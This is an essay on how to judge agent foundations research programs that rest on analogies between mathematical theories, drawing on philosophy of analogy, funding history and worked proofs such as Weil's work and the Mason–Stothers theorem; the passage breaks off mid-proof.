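# How to judge research programs in agent foundations that are justified by analogy

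## What agent foundations is and why it argues from analogy

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoners are and how they should reason. Its researchers hope it will help make advanced AI safe. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a person, a chess program, and perhaps a future AI system that runs a company. Researchers look for statements that hold for all agents, whatever they run on. Arb Research's December 2025 survey of technical AI safety describes roughly the following plan. Researchers first work out what agents are and what it would mean for one to be aligned, that is, to pursue what its makers intend. They then look for impossibility results and for conditions that any aligned system must meet. Eventually they hope to design systems that stay safe even while examining and modifying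 themselves.

Many of the field's problems arise because a standard theory of rational behavior assumes something that no physical machine has, most obviously unlimited computing power. For example, standard probability theory gives every provable statement probability 1, so a reasoner who obeyed it would already know every digit of π. For a real program, one in ten seems a sensible estimate of the probability that digit number 10^100 is a 7. The standard rules forbid that estimate because arithmetic already determines the digit.

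Decision theory has a similar gap. Its standard models place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game who sees the screen and presses buttons but whom nothing in the game can affect. An AI system, however, runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about. People can copy, edit or predict it, and its memory is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes that memory. The *Agent Foundations* topic page on the discussion site LessWrong takes most of its list of open confusions from *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on such difficulties.

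Agent foundations also studies cooperation between programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Unlike people, programs that can read each other's source code can search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Whether two such programs will cooperate with each other is a question in mathematical logic.

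### Why the researchers prove theorems

According to its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. No AI system could then hold a decent conversation, let alone pursue a goal across a range of ordinary tasks, so people who worried about far more capable systems had almost nothing to run experiments on.

Alex Altair, who runs a small research group called Dovetail, thinks the shortage of experiments matters little. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) reports never having felt the need for one. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet, that building one to see what it does would be too dangerous, and that existing models do not display the phenomenon in question. Altair also holds that the field already has the information it needs, since people know the mathematics of computation and how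 learning algorithms work. They lack an understanding of what follows, much as a mathematician can know all the axioms and still not know whether a conjecture is true. Altair takes as a model Alan Turing, who worked out in 1936 what machines can and cannot compute, and doubts that Turing got past any obstacle in that paper by running an experiment.

A reader of Altair's essay replied that we can already study humans and cheap, somewhat agentic AI models, and that a theory of agency with no implications for either is unlikely to be right about future agents. This objection is central to the dispute over whether ideal agents resemble real ones. The reader also distrusted the appeal to Turing, because computation may be unusually easy to define, and nobody has managed to define many other intuitive notions.

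A shortage of systems to study is a much weaker justification for arguing from analogy now than it was in 2013. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* in 2026 that frontier systems "can make nontrivial theoretical progress". Systems that do some of the field's own mathematics are at least candidates for what the field wants to understand.

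Researchers who work by proof have to decide what to prove, a difficulty that experiments would not remove. *Deconfusion*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and should have certain provable properties, and that the work "hasn't succeeded yet". Until the theorem is proved, something else has to support the intuition. Very often the support is a neighboring theory in which the corresponding object exists and the corresponding theorem holds.

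### One such argument, step by step

Take a learner that predicts a sequence of observations. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of them a complete probability distribution over everything it might observe, and gives each hypothesis h a positive starting weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1. Its own forecast is the weighted average

M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x),

and conditioning M on the observations so far comes to the same thing as applying Bayes's rule to the weights. Now suppose that one hypothesis on the list, μ, is the true distribution. The other terms in the sum cannot be negative, so M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every sequence x. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

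ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

The left side, averaged over the sequences that μ generates, equals the learner's total expected error across all the steps of x. The error at each step is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The right side does not depend on the length of x, so if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the learner's total expected error is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, no matter how many steps there are. Because this total stays finite over infinitely many steps, the expected error per step must approach zero.

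This guarantee is very good, but it depends entirely on μ being on the list, because the bound is infinite when w(μ) = 0. A learner in the physical world is unlikely to have the exact truth on its list, and the problem is worst when its world contains a second learner. Each would need the other among its hypotheses. But each does more computation than any hypothesis on its own list, since it has to run them all, so two evenly matched learners tend not to be on each other's lists. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls this the "grain of truth problem" and says that it prevents researchers from using classical learning theory to analyze situations with several agents.

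Vanessa Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of distributions, which specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open. One of these sets can contain the truth even if the truth is much too complicated for the learner to write down. The old theory guarantees success to a learner that has the exact truth on its list of hypotheses, a requirement no real learner meets. The new theory drops that requirement and otherwise looks much the same, so by analogy it should have similar guarantees.

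In any argument of this kind, the source theory is the one in which a result is already known, here Bayesian learning with the truth on the list of hypotheses. The target theory is the neighboring one in which researchers hope for a similar result, here learning with sets. A transfer carries a definition, statement or proof from the source theory to the target theory.

A definition may carry over from one theory to another even when the statement or proof that uses it does not. In the example, the definition of a hypothesis carries over with one change. The statement has to be rewritten, because if the best hypothesis leaves half the world unspecified, no learner can use it to predict that half. The most one can ask is that the learner do as well as the set allows. The proof does not carry over as it stands, because its one inequality compares M with a single weighted distribution μ. Until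 someone finds another proof, the resemblance between the two theories is the main reason to expect the result.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who defends a research program in this way may be claiming any of the following:

1. The transfer will succeed as mathematics. Someone will state the hoped-for theorem in the target theory and prove it.
2. The theorem will describe real AI systems.
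3. The work deserves researchers' time and donors' money now.

It is easy to slide between them. Kosoy writes that the theory "will be ultimately applicable to rigorous analysis of threat models" involving unaligned AI. For that to be true the theory has to get finished and then has to fit the systems, and the sentence appears in a request for a salary. (Further down Kosoy is more guarded, and lists a research direction that turns out largely unsuccessful among the likeliest ways to fail.)

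The claims need different evidence. A resemblance between two theories is evidence about whether there is a theorem to find, but much weaker evidence about whether trained neural networks satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which somebody has to check on the networks. The reader who answered Altair gives an example from complexity theory, where a correct proof can show that an algorithm runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) even though the constants involved are so large that nobody could ever use the algorithm.

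Whether work should be funded now depends on its cost, the alternatives and how much time is left, so people can decide either way without changing their minds about the mathematics. MIRI's leaders considered redirecting the agent foundations team or sponsoring it as an independent group, and MIRI (2024) then announced that it and the team would part ways. I don't read this as a judgment on any theorem, since the stated worry was about "significant results within the relevant timeframes" and MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the same notice.

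In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Jeremy Gillen expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety research in general, but continues with agent foundations anyway. Resolution as a whole takes a similar view. Its launch statement describes a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", that Resolution wants to fund because a single success would be worth so much. A funder can be right to pay for an attempted transfer even if they think it will probably fail.

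### Who does the work and who pays for it

MIRI has left the field. Its research page, as saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, describes its current focus as an attempt to halt the development of increasingly general AI. For two years after the split, its former researchers had no shared organization. A new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for funding on behalf of several of them, but a commenter on the 2024 newsletter reported that it got rather little. Demski worked independently, and Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026) lists grants and donations that covered 2025 and 2026.

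This changed with Resolution, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit devoted to singular learning theory, started in June 2026, at first under the name Sequent. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. Demski, Garrabrant, Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni now form an agent foundations team at Resolution, one part of a much larger organization. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, so the team again depends on one institution's continued interest, as it did at MIRI.

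The field's other groups are small. Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. It spent about $400,000 in the year before its undated funding proposal, from sources that included the British research agency ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. The proposal sought money for a third researcher but raised nothing. The group has kept publishing, including three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026. Dovetail runs fellowships. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned the field's March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University for about 35 people. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, works on heuristic arguments.

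Public money has come mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with government, company and charitable backers. It drew more than 800 applications, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund covers alignment research generally, from economics to cognitive science, and only some of its listed research areas, such as learning theory, are relevant to agent foundations. The institute at first promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program that year was unlikely.

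AI may soon change what such research costs. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a Resolution researcher directed AI agents to write a computer-checkable proof of resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in geometry on which singular learning theory relies. The job took about a week and $135,000 of computation, and produced about 600,000 lines of code. The $135,000 is a third of what Kosoy's group spent in a year, and mathematicians had already proved the theorem. If the price falls, trying a doubtful transfer will be easier to justify, even if it is no more likely to succeed. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up the team's work, though Gillen is unsure how much it will.

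### Four programs that rest on analogies

Gillen counts infra-Bayesianism and logical induction as part of the tradition that began at MIRI. Heuristic arguments and singular learning theory have other origins, and Arb Research lists them under separate headings. But their defenders also apply results that hold in one theory to another theory where those results might hold.

- Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a set of distributions, in the hope of keeping the guarantees of Bayesian learning when the world is too complicated for the learner to describe exactly.
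- Logical induction gives a reasoner with limited computing power a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted, and bounded versions of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, do a related job for programs that can search only through proofs of limited length.
- Work on heuristic arguments looks for a substitute for proof that can explain and predict a neural network's behavior where a full proof is out of reach, and its current target, according to Arb Research, is predictions certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling the network's outputs.
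- Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings produce the same behavior, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on it to argue that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a network's internal structure, although engineers train such networks by gradient descent and not by Bayes's rule.

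## When an analogy between two theories counts as evidence

Defenders of all four programs infer something about a target theory from its resemblance to a source theory. We can't judge the strength of such an inference by counting the similarities and differences between the two theories, although John Stuart Mill thought about analogy in roughly this way. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as" among swans obeys the same laws as "has the same length as" among line segments. For instance, if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that segments of the same length do too.

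### Known similarities, known differences and open features

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave later writers their basic tool, a table with the source of an analogy in one column and the target in the other. Some rows list known similarities, some list known differences, and the rest list open features, which the source has and the target may or may not have. The conclusion of an argument by analogy is always that the target has one of these open features. In the table for infra-Bayesianism, the learner's list of hypotheses is a known similarity, the change from single distributions to sets of distributions is a known difference, and the hoped-for guarantees were an open feature when the program began.

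Hesse's main point is that a shared feature supports the conclusion only if, in the source, it is related to the feature one hopes to carry over. The laws that "has the same color as" obeys have nothing to do with why swans flock, so it is irrelevant that segments obey them too. Hesse wanted the link within the source to be causal. People also had to be able to notice the similarities before they had any theory of the matter, and there could be no known essential difference between the source and the target.

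These requirements are too strict for mathematics. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one expects the cube to have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, and it does. But geometry has no causal relations, and rectangles differ from boxes in ways that most people would call essential, such as the number of dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the particular argument, which Hesse's requirement doesn't take into account.

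In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya called two systems analogous "if they agree in clearly definable relations of their respective parts" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Swans and segments meet this definition, so it isn't enough by itself. Pólya added that our confidence in the conclusion should grow with our hope that the two systems have a common ground, some deeper fact from which both results would follow. By this standard, the swan analogy is useless because nobody expects one theory to cover both flocking and length. However, Pólya gave no procedure for telling a reasonable hope from wishful thinking.

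### Bartha's test: look at what the proof uses

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) tried to supply a procedure for judging analogical arguments. On his view, a good one must state a clear relationship in the source, and that relationship must be capable of generalizing. In mathematics the relationship is a proof, and the test is to write out a proof of the source result, list the facts and concepts it uses, and look for a counterpart to each in the target. At least one must have a counterpart known to hold there, and none may have a counterpart known to fail. A conjecture that passes is plausible in the sense that it deserves investigation.

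Bartha's best-known example starts with the fact that the three medians of a triangle, which join each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, always meet in one point. A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces, and its medians join each corner to the centroid of the opposite face, the point where that face's own medians meet. The question is whether these four medians also meet in one point.

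One proof of the triangle fact uses Ceva's theorem. Mark a point on each side of a triangle ABC, with X on AB, Y on BC and Z on CA, and join each point to the opposite corner. The three lines meet in one point exactly when

(AX/XB) · (BY/YC) · (CZ/ZA) = 1.

Ceva's theorem gives a short proof that the medians of a triangle meet at one point. Each median ends at a midpoint, which divides a side into two equal lengths, so each ratio in the theorem is 1 and their product is 1, as the theorem requires. It is hard to see how to use this proof for a tetrahedron. The marked points now lie inside faces, so they no longer divide an edge into two lengths whose ratio one could take. Lines in space also usually miss each other, whereas two lines in a plane meet unless they are parallel. Ceva's theorem is therefore a missing ingredient, meaning something that the source proof uses and the target lacks,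 and the whole proof depends on it. Bartha concludes that an analogy that relies on Ceva's theorem does not make the conjecture about the tetrahedron plausible.

Another proof uses coordinates, so that one can add points together and take averages. The midpoint of AB is (A + B)/2. Start at C and go two thirds of the way to that midpoint. The point reached is

(1/3) · C + (2/3) · (A + B)/2 = (A + B + C)/3.

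The right side treats the three corners alike, so starting from A or B would have led to the same point, which therefore lies on all three medians. In the tetrahedron, the centroid of face ABC is (A + B + C)/3. Start at D and go three quarters of the way to it:

(1/4) · D + (3/4) · (A + B + C)/3 = (A + B + C + D)/4.

This expression is symmetric in the four corners, so the four medians meet at one point. Only the fractions in the proof had to change. Although the conjecture is true, a mathematician who knew only the proof from Ceva's theorem would have had much less reason to expect it than one who knew the proof by averaging.

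The test can also pass a false conjecture. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Suppose that in some group (ab)² = a²b² for every a and b, which means abab = aabb. Canceling the a on the left and the b on the right of each side leaves ba = ab, so the order of operations never matters in that group. By analogy, one might conjecture that the same follows from (ab)³ = a³b³. The proof for squares uses only laws that hold in every group, so none of its assumptions can fail in the new case, and Bartha counts the conjecture as plausible. But canceling in ababab = aaabbb leaves only baba = aabb, and the conjecture is false. In one group of 27 operations, doing any operation three times has no effect, so the equation always holds, but the order of operations still matters.

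A list of assumptions doesn't show how the proof uses them. The proof for squares works because canceling one letter at each end leaves exactly two letters on each side, and no one would think to list that as an assumption. The remedy is to try the source proof in the target and see where it fails, which takes one line here.

### Cangiotti and Nappo's three conditions

The group example comes from *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice* (Cangiotti and Nappo, 2023). Cangiotti and Nappo think Bartha gave up on Hesse too soon, and they adapt Hesse's requirements to mathematics as three conditions: materiality, relevance and no essential difference.

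Materiality requires that the similarities matter to mathematicians before anyone uses them in the argument, which excludes manufactured resemblances. For example, the area of a rectangle, xy, can be written as 3x⁰ + xy − 3 sin⁰(y), because the extra terms cancel, and one can continue this pattern to three dimensions by raising the exponents. The resulting likeness between the formulas is no reason to believe anything about boxes. The condition still allows mathematicians to redescribe a case if they have independent reasons for the new description. They can rewrite any symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers that is its own mirror image across the diagonal) so that all its nonzero entries lie on the diagonal, but the direct analogue in infinitely many dimensions is false. The correct theorem needed a new description of the finite case in terms of projection-valued measures. Cangiotti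 and Nappo accept this description because projection-valued measures already had a place in measure theory.

Evidence for a new description can also come later. *The making of a mathematical notion by analogy* (Heuer, Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya, 2025) studies how mathematicians extended the Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a network once, from finite networks to infinite ones. It argues that mathematicians choose a new notion over its competitors mainly because it fits the surrounding mathematics and lets them prove publishable results.

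Cangiotti and Nappo's relevance condition requires a robust mathematical connection in the source and a serious possibility that the same kind of connection exists in the target. Removing the middle point splits an interval in two but leaves a solid ball in one piece. The inference that the ball would split because the interval does passes Bartha's test, though Bartha agrees that it is implausible and rejects it by pointing to the disk, which also stays in one piece. Cangiotti and Nappo can reject it without considering the disk, because a point has one dimension fewer than an interval but three fewer than a ball, so there is little reason to expect it to cut both. Their condition also suggests the right conjecture, that a plane cuts the ball in two.

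They think Bartha has the medians example backward. The lack of a clear analogue of Ceva's theorem does not show that anything in the proof is false for tetrahedra, so the argument should pass Bartha's test as he states it. More importantly, they find the analogy strongest in plain geometry, where a median joins a corner to the center of mass of the opposite side or face. They argue that using coordinates reduces this to a likeness between formulas.

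The two sides are closer here than they seem, because the geometric intuition that Cangiotti and Nappo prefer relies on the proof by averaging, which they say weakens the analogy. If equal weights sit at the four corners of a tetrahedron, three of them balance at the centroid of their face, so the balance point of all four lies on the median, the line from that centroid to the remaining corner. The same holds for every corner, and there is only one balance point, so all four medians pass through it. This is the proof by averaging in physical terms. Cangiotti and Nappo are still right that a failed proof counts for little when another might succeed. An analogy is about as strong as the best source proof anyone has found for it.

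No essential difference, their remaining condition, calls for an overall judgment about whether the source is still a suitable model once the known differences are in view. They try it on the Basel problem, which Pietro Mengoli posed in 1650: what is the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …? Leonhard Euler found the answer in 1735 by treating a function as though it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin(x)/x also takes the value 1 at zero, and its roots are π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Multiplying the factors in pairs gives

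sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

The same function has a power series that begins 1 − x²/6. Multiplying out the product gives x² the coefficient −(1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …), which must equal −1/6. Multiplying both sides by −π² gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

Cangiotti and Nappo see two analogies in this argument. They are fairly convinced by the inference that expressions with the same roots are the same function, partly because products of the first few factors visibly approximate the curve. They are less convinced by the comparison of coefficients, because the algebra of polynomials relies on a finite degree, which a power series lacks. They leave open whether that difference is essential.

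Their ranking is doubtful because the step that felt strong, from equal roots to equal functions, could have failed. Multiplying sin(x)/x by eˣ gives a different function with exactly the same roots and the same value at zero. The step therefore needed a further fact, which the theory of infinite products supplied about a century later. Once the function is known to equal the product, comparing coefficients is safe, because this product converges well. A much better reason to trust Euler's answer is that the first thousand terms add up to 1.6439, close to π²/6, which is 1.6449. A consequence of the analogy that people can check long before they have a proof provides an early test, and this one requires no judgment about what is essential.

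Cangiotti and Nappo say that Bartha's test allows a faulty assumption in a calculation by Srinivasa Ramanujan. Let S = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + …, and subtract 4S, written with inserted zeros as 0 + 4 + 0 + 8 + …. This gives −3S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which is the power series of 1/(1 + x)² at x = 1, where the function equals 1/4. Hence S = −1/12. Cangiotti and Nappo call this conclusion "complete nonsense" and blame the assumption that zeros can be inserted into an infinite sum as freely as into a finite one. They say their own test rejects the assumption because a sum of positive numbers should not be negative.

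Cangiotti and Nappo reject Ramanujan's argument by looking at its conclusion, which helps only when the conclusion is visibly absurd. Yet −1/12 is the value at −1 of the Riemann zeta function, which equals the sum of 1/nˢ where that sum converges and is also defined where it doesn't. Ramanujan's analogy therefore gave a false statement about sums but the right value for the zeta function. Cangiotti and Nappo admit that their conditions are vague, and they mean them to clarify disagreements among mathematicians, not to settle them. Bartha's procedure has gaps, but it is more useful for judging a program before its results are in, because two people who disagree can go through the same proof line by line.

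### Probably true and worth pursuing

Calling a conjecture plausible can mean that it has a fair probability of being true or, more weakly, that it is worth researching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping these senses apart and says that analogies in mathematics are almost always meant to show plausibility in the weaker sense.

Probability is an awkward way to model the support an analogy gives. Bayes's rule changes a probability when new evidence arrives, but people often notice an analogy between facts they have known for years. And if standard probability theory already gives a provable conjecture probability 1, an analogy can't make it more likely. Nappo and Cangiotti (2023), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, therefore distinguish two roles. An analogy can raise confidence step by step, which they model with Bayes's rule, or it can inform a mathematician's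 starting confidence when there is no new evidence.

Nyrup, in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, argues that an analogy can justify work on a model without making the model more probable. In 1928 George Gamow proposed treating the atomic nucleus like a drop of water held together by surface tension. An earlier version of the paper, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, recounts what followed. Gamow's predictions of nuclear binding energy were accurate only for the lighter elements, an attempt to repair them led to a paradox, and by the summer of 1930 he was turning to other work. Ernest Rutherford called the model "imperfect and speculative" but still found it very interesting. Nobody in 1930 had much reason to think the model true, but other physicists revised it after the discovery of the neutron, and in 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear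 fission.

The value of working on a conjecture depends on more than its probability p. Write T for the value of learning that it is true and F for the value of learning that it is false. Let a be the chance that the work settles the matter if the conjecture is true, b the same chance if it is false, and C the cost. Then the expected value of the work is

p · a · T + (1 − p) · b · F − C.

Nyrup's formula also allows for misleading evidence, but that matters less when the evidence is a proof that others can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof would be worth 100 and a refutation 20, and that a year's work has a 5% chance of finding a proof if there is one and a 50% chance of finding a counterexample if there is one. Before subtracting the effort involved, the year is worth 7.5 if the conjecture has a 50% probability of being true, but only 6 if that probability is 80%. In this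 example, the more probable conjecture is less worth pursuing because it is much easier to refute than to prove.

On Nyrup's account, the drop analogy helped by letting physicists reuse methods they already understood. This reduced the work involved, and any explanation they found would be easier to understand than one built from scratch. Infra-Bayesianism can have these benefits too, because most of its definitions come from ordinary learning theory.

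The main objection to separating pursuit from probability comes from the philosopher of physics Richard Dawid. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he grants that researchers have practical reasons for choosing a theory, such as the ease of developing it. But he argues that these reasons can decide the choice only if the alternatives are about equally promising, so a strong commitment to a theory still needs some reason to think it will succeed. This is right but incomplete. Familiar methods are as easy to apply to a bad analogy as to a good one, and when p is close to zero, no defensible value of T will make the first term of the formula large. Dawid also says that fields that aim at use are different. Medical researchers want a cure that works, and an untested one has little value to them however likely it is to work. Agent foundations is more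 like medicine than cosmology in this respect, so deciding what to pursue matters more than having a precise degree of belief.

### Trusting a theory before the test

Dawid asks how physicists can reasonably trust string theory, which has no experimental support. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, sets out Dawid's three arguments: physicists have searched long and hard for an alternative and found none, the theory has unexpectedly solved problems it was not built to solve, and earlier theories from the same research tradition mostly turned out well. Each is supposed to raise the probability that the theory is viable, meaning that its predictions would agree with all the data anyone could collect in a given range of conditions.

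The physicist Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, replies that any theory lacks alternatives if one makes suitable assumptions. String theorists call their theory the only game in town, and supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same of theirs. Rovelli accepts such arguments for a preliminary appraisal, but warns that people who have devoted their lives to a theory use them to explain away unfavorable results. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%, although experiments had not found the particles that many theorists expected at low energies. Dawid answers that "confirmation" here means only a rise in probability and does not imply that a theory needs no further testing. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that even the formal proof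 of such a rise cannot convince an empiricist who doubted the idea beforehand.

Ruiz de Olano has a different complaint, which fits mathematics better. In 1960 the physicist J. J. Sakurai defended a theory of the strong nuclear force by pointing to the unexpected connections it made. He admitted that serious theoretical problems kept it from being viable, and argued only that it deserved more work. So unexpected connections can be a reason to keep working on a theory even when they aren't a reason to believe it.

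Dawid's argument from missing alternatives is the weakest of his arguments for agent foundations, because it requires a long search by many capable people and few people have worked in this field. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) recommends pursuing several rival theories where tests are scarce, as the only remedy against the decay of a research program. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, agrees at least that taking arguments like his seriously is a reason to pursue alternatives rather than suppress them.

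Unexpected connections are better evidence if nobody designed the target theory to produce them. The argument from past success depends on a record of relevantly similar transfers. Mathematics has a long record of such transfers, including failures as well as successes.

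## From polynomials to whole numbers

The longest and best documented transfer in that record is from polynomials to whole numbers. Number theorists began to compare the two seriously in the 1920s, and in November 2026 the comparison led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers for more than a century. The source theory is the arithmetic of polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The smallest finite field has only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0.

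### Why polynomials behave like whole numbers

Dividing 23 by 7 leaves a remainder smaller than 7, and dividing one polynomial by another leaves a remainder of lower degree. Euclid's argument for unique factorization needs only this property, so every polynomial is also a product of irreducible ones in essentially one way. For example, if the coefficients are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, then x² + x + 1 is irreducible because neither 0 nor 1 is a root, while x² + 1 factors as (x + 1)² because the middle term 2x is 0. Just as division by 7 has seven possible remainders, division by x² + x + 1 has four (0, 1, x and x + 1), so 4 is a natural measure of that polynomial's size.

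| Whole numbers | Polynomials over a field with q elements |
|---|---|
| a prime, such as 7 | an irreducible polynomial, such as x² + x + 1 when q = 2 |
| size n, the number of remainders on division by n | size qᵈ for a polynomial of degree d |
| number field: fractions together with a root such as √−5 | function field: ratios of polynomials together with a root such as √(x³ + x + 1) |
| no constants | constants, the q elements of the field |
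| no derivative | a derivative |

Primes and irreducible polynomials also become rarer at matching rates. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, and about one in n of the polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1 is irreducible. For degree 10 and q = 2, this estimate gives 1024/10 = 102.4, and the true count is 99. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. In both cases the error is well below the square root of the number of candidates. It is 3.4 compared with 32 for the polynomials, and about 130 compared with 1,000 for the whole numbers.

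The Riemann hypothesis (1859) concerns the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. It states that all the zeros of ζ, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes up to x can stray from its expected value. Roughly, the error never grows much faster than √x.

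For polynomials, the corresponding sum is easy to compute. There are qⁿ polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1, each of size qⁿ, so the sum is 1 + q¹⁻ˢ + q²⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾ + … = 1/(1 − q¹⁻ˢ). This is never zero, so the Riemann hypothesis holds trivially. As Emil Artin found in his 1921 thesis, the hypothesis becomes interesting in function fields, because the zeros there depend on the number of points on a curve.

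Take the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 in arithmetic modulo 5, where the squares are 0, 1 and 4. For x = 0, 2, 3 and 4 the right side is 1, 1, 1 and 4, and each of these gives two values of y. For x = 1 it is 3, which is not a square. Together with one point at infinity, the curve has 9 points, 3 more than a straight line has. Its zeta function is zero exactly when

1 + 3T + 5T² = 0, where T = 5⁻ˢ.

The coefficient 3 is the surplus of points. Since 3² is less than 4 · 5, the two roots are complex conjugates. Their product is 1/5, so each has absolute value 1/√5, and therefore s has real part 1/2. For curves of this kind, the Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the number of points differs from q + 1 by at most 2√q.

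### What Weil wanted from the comparison

Helmut Hasse proved that claim in 1933. André Weil wanted the corresponding bound for every curve, and he saw it as part of a larger plan. He described the plan in a 1940 letter from a French military prison to his sister, the philosopher Simone Weil. He compared three theories to an inscription in three languages, with only fragments of each to go on. The first concerned number fields, the second function fields over finite fields, and the third Riemann's surfaces and complex functions, where mathematicians can use geometry and calculus. Weil hoped to carry ideas from Riemann's surfaces to number fields by way of function fields, which are close to both.

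Weil's own proof took the first of these steps. A point on a curve has coordinates in the field with q elements exactly when the Frobenius map, which raises each coordinate to the power q, leaves the point unchanged. Weil took two copies of the curve, which together form a surface, and drew two curves on it: the diagonal, made of the pairs (P, P), and the graph of the Frobenius map. These two curves cross once for every point he wanted to count. A general inequality about crossings on surfaces bounds the difference between the count and q + 1 by 2g√q, where g, the genus, measures the curve's complexity and equals 1 in the example above. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026), a bicentennial essay, lists the publications: a short paper in 1941, a book on the foundations of algebraic geometry in 1946, and the monograph on curves in 1948.

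Whole numbers have no Frobenius map, and nobody knew how to make a surface out of two copies of them. Number theorists had other reasons to believe the original Riemann hypothesis, including models that treat the primes as random, and by 2021 computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros. But none of this is a reason to think that Weil's proof could work for whole numbers.

### The Mason–Stothers theorem and the abc conjecture

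A smaller transfer shows exactly where a proof fails. Suppose that a + b = c, where a, b and c are polynomials with complex coefficients, are not all constant, and share no roots. Let N be the number of different roots of abc. Walter Stothers proved in 1981 that a, b and c all have degree at most N − 1, and Richard Mason found the same theorem independently a few years later. For example, in (x − 1)² + 4x = (x + 1)², the roots of abc are 1, 0 and −1, so N = 3, and the highest degree is 2, which equals the limit.

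The proof starts by differentiating the equation to get a′ + b′ = c′. Let W = ab′ − a′b. Substituting b = c − a shows that W also equals ac′ − a′c, and substituting a = c − b gives cb′ − c′b. If r is a root of a that occurs m times, then it occurs at least m − 1 times in a′, and so at least m − 1 times in W. The same goes for the roots of b and c. Adding up all these repetitions, W has at least

deg a + deg b + deg c − N

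roots. But differentiation lowers the degree by one, so W has degree at most deg a + deg b − 1. W is not zero, since otherwise a would divide a′, which has lower degree, and a would have to be constant, as would b. A nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, and comparing the two numbers gives deg c ≤ N − 1. The other two expressions for W give the same bound for a and b.

Fermat's last theorem for polynomials follows at once. Suppose fⁿ + gⁿ = hⁿ, with no common roots and not all three constant.

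- The theorem gives n · deg f ≤ deg f + deg g + deg h − 1, and the same bound for n · deg g and n · deg h.
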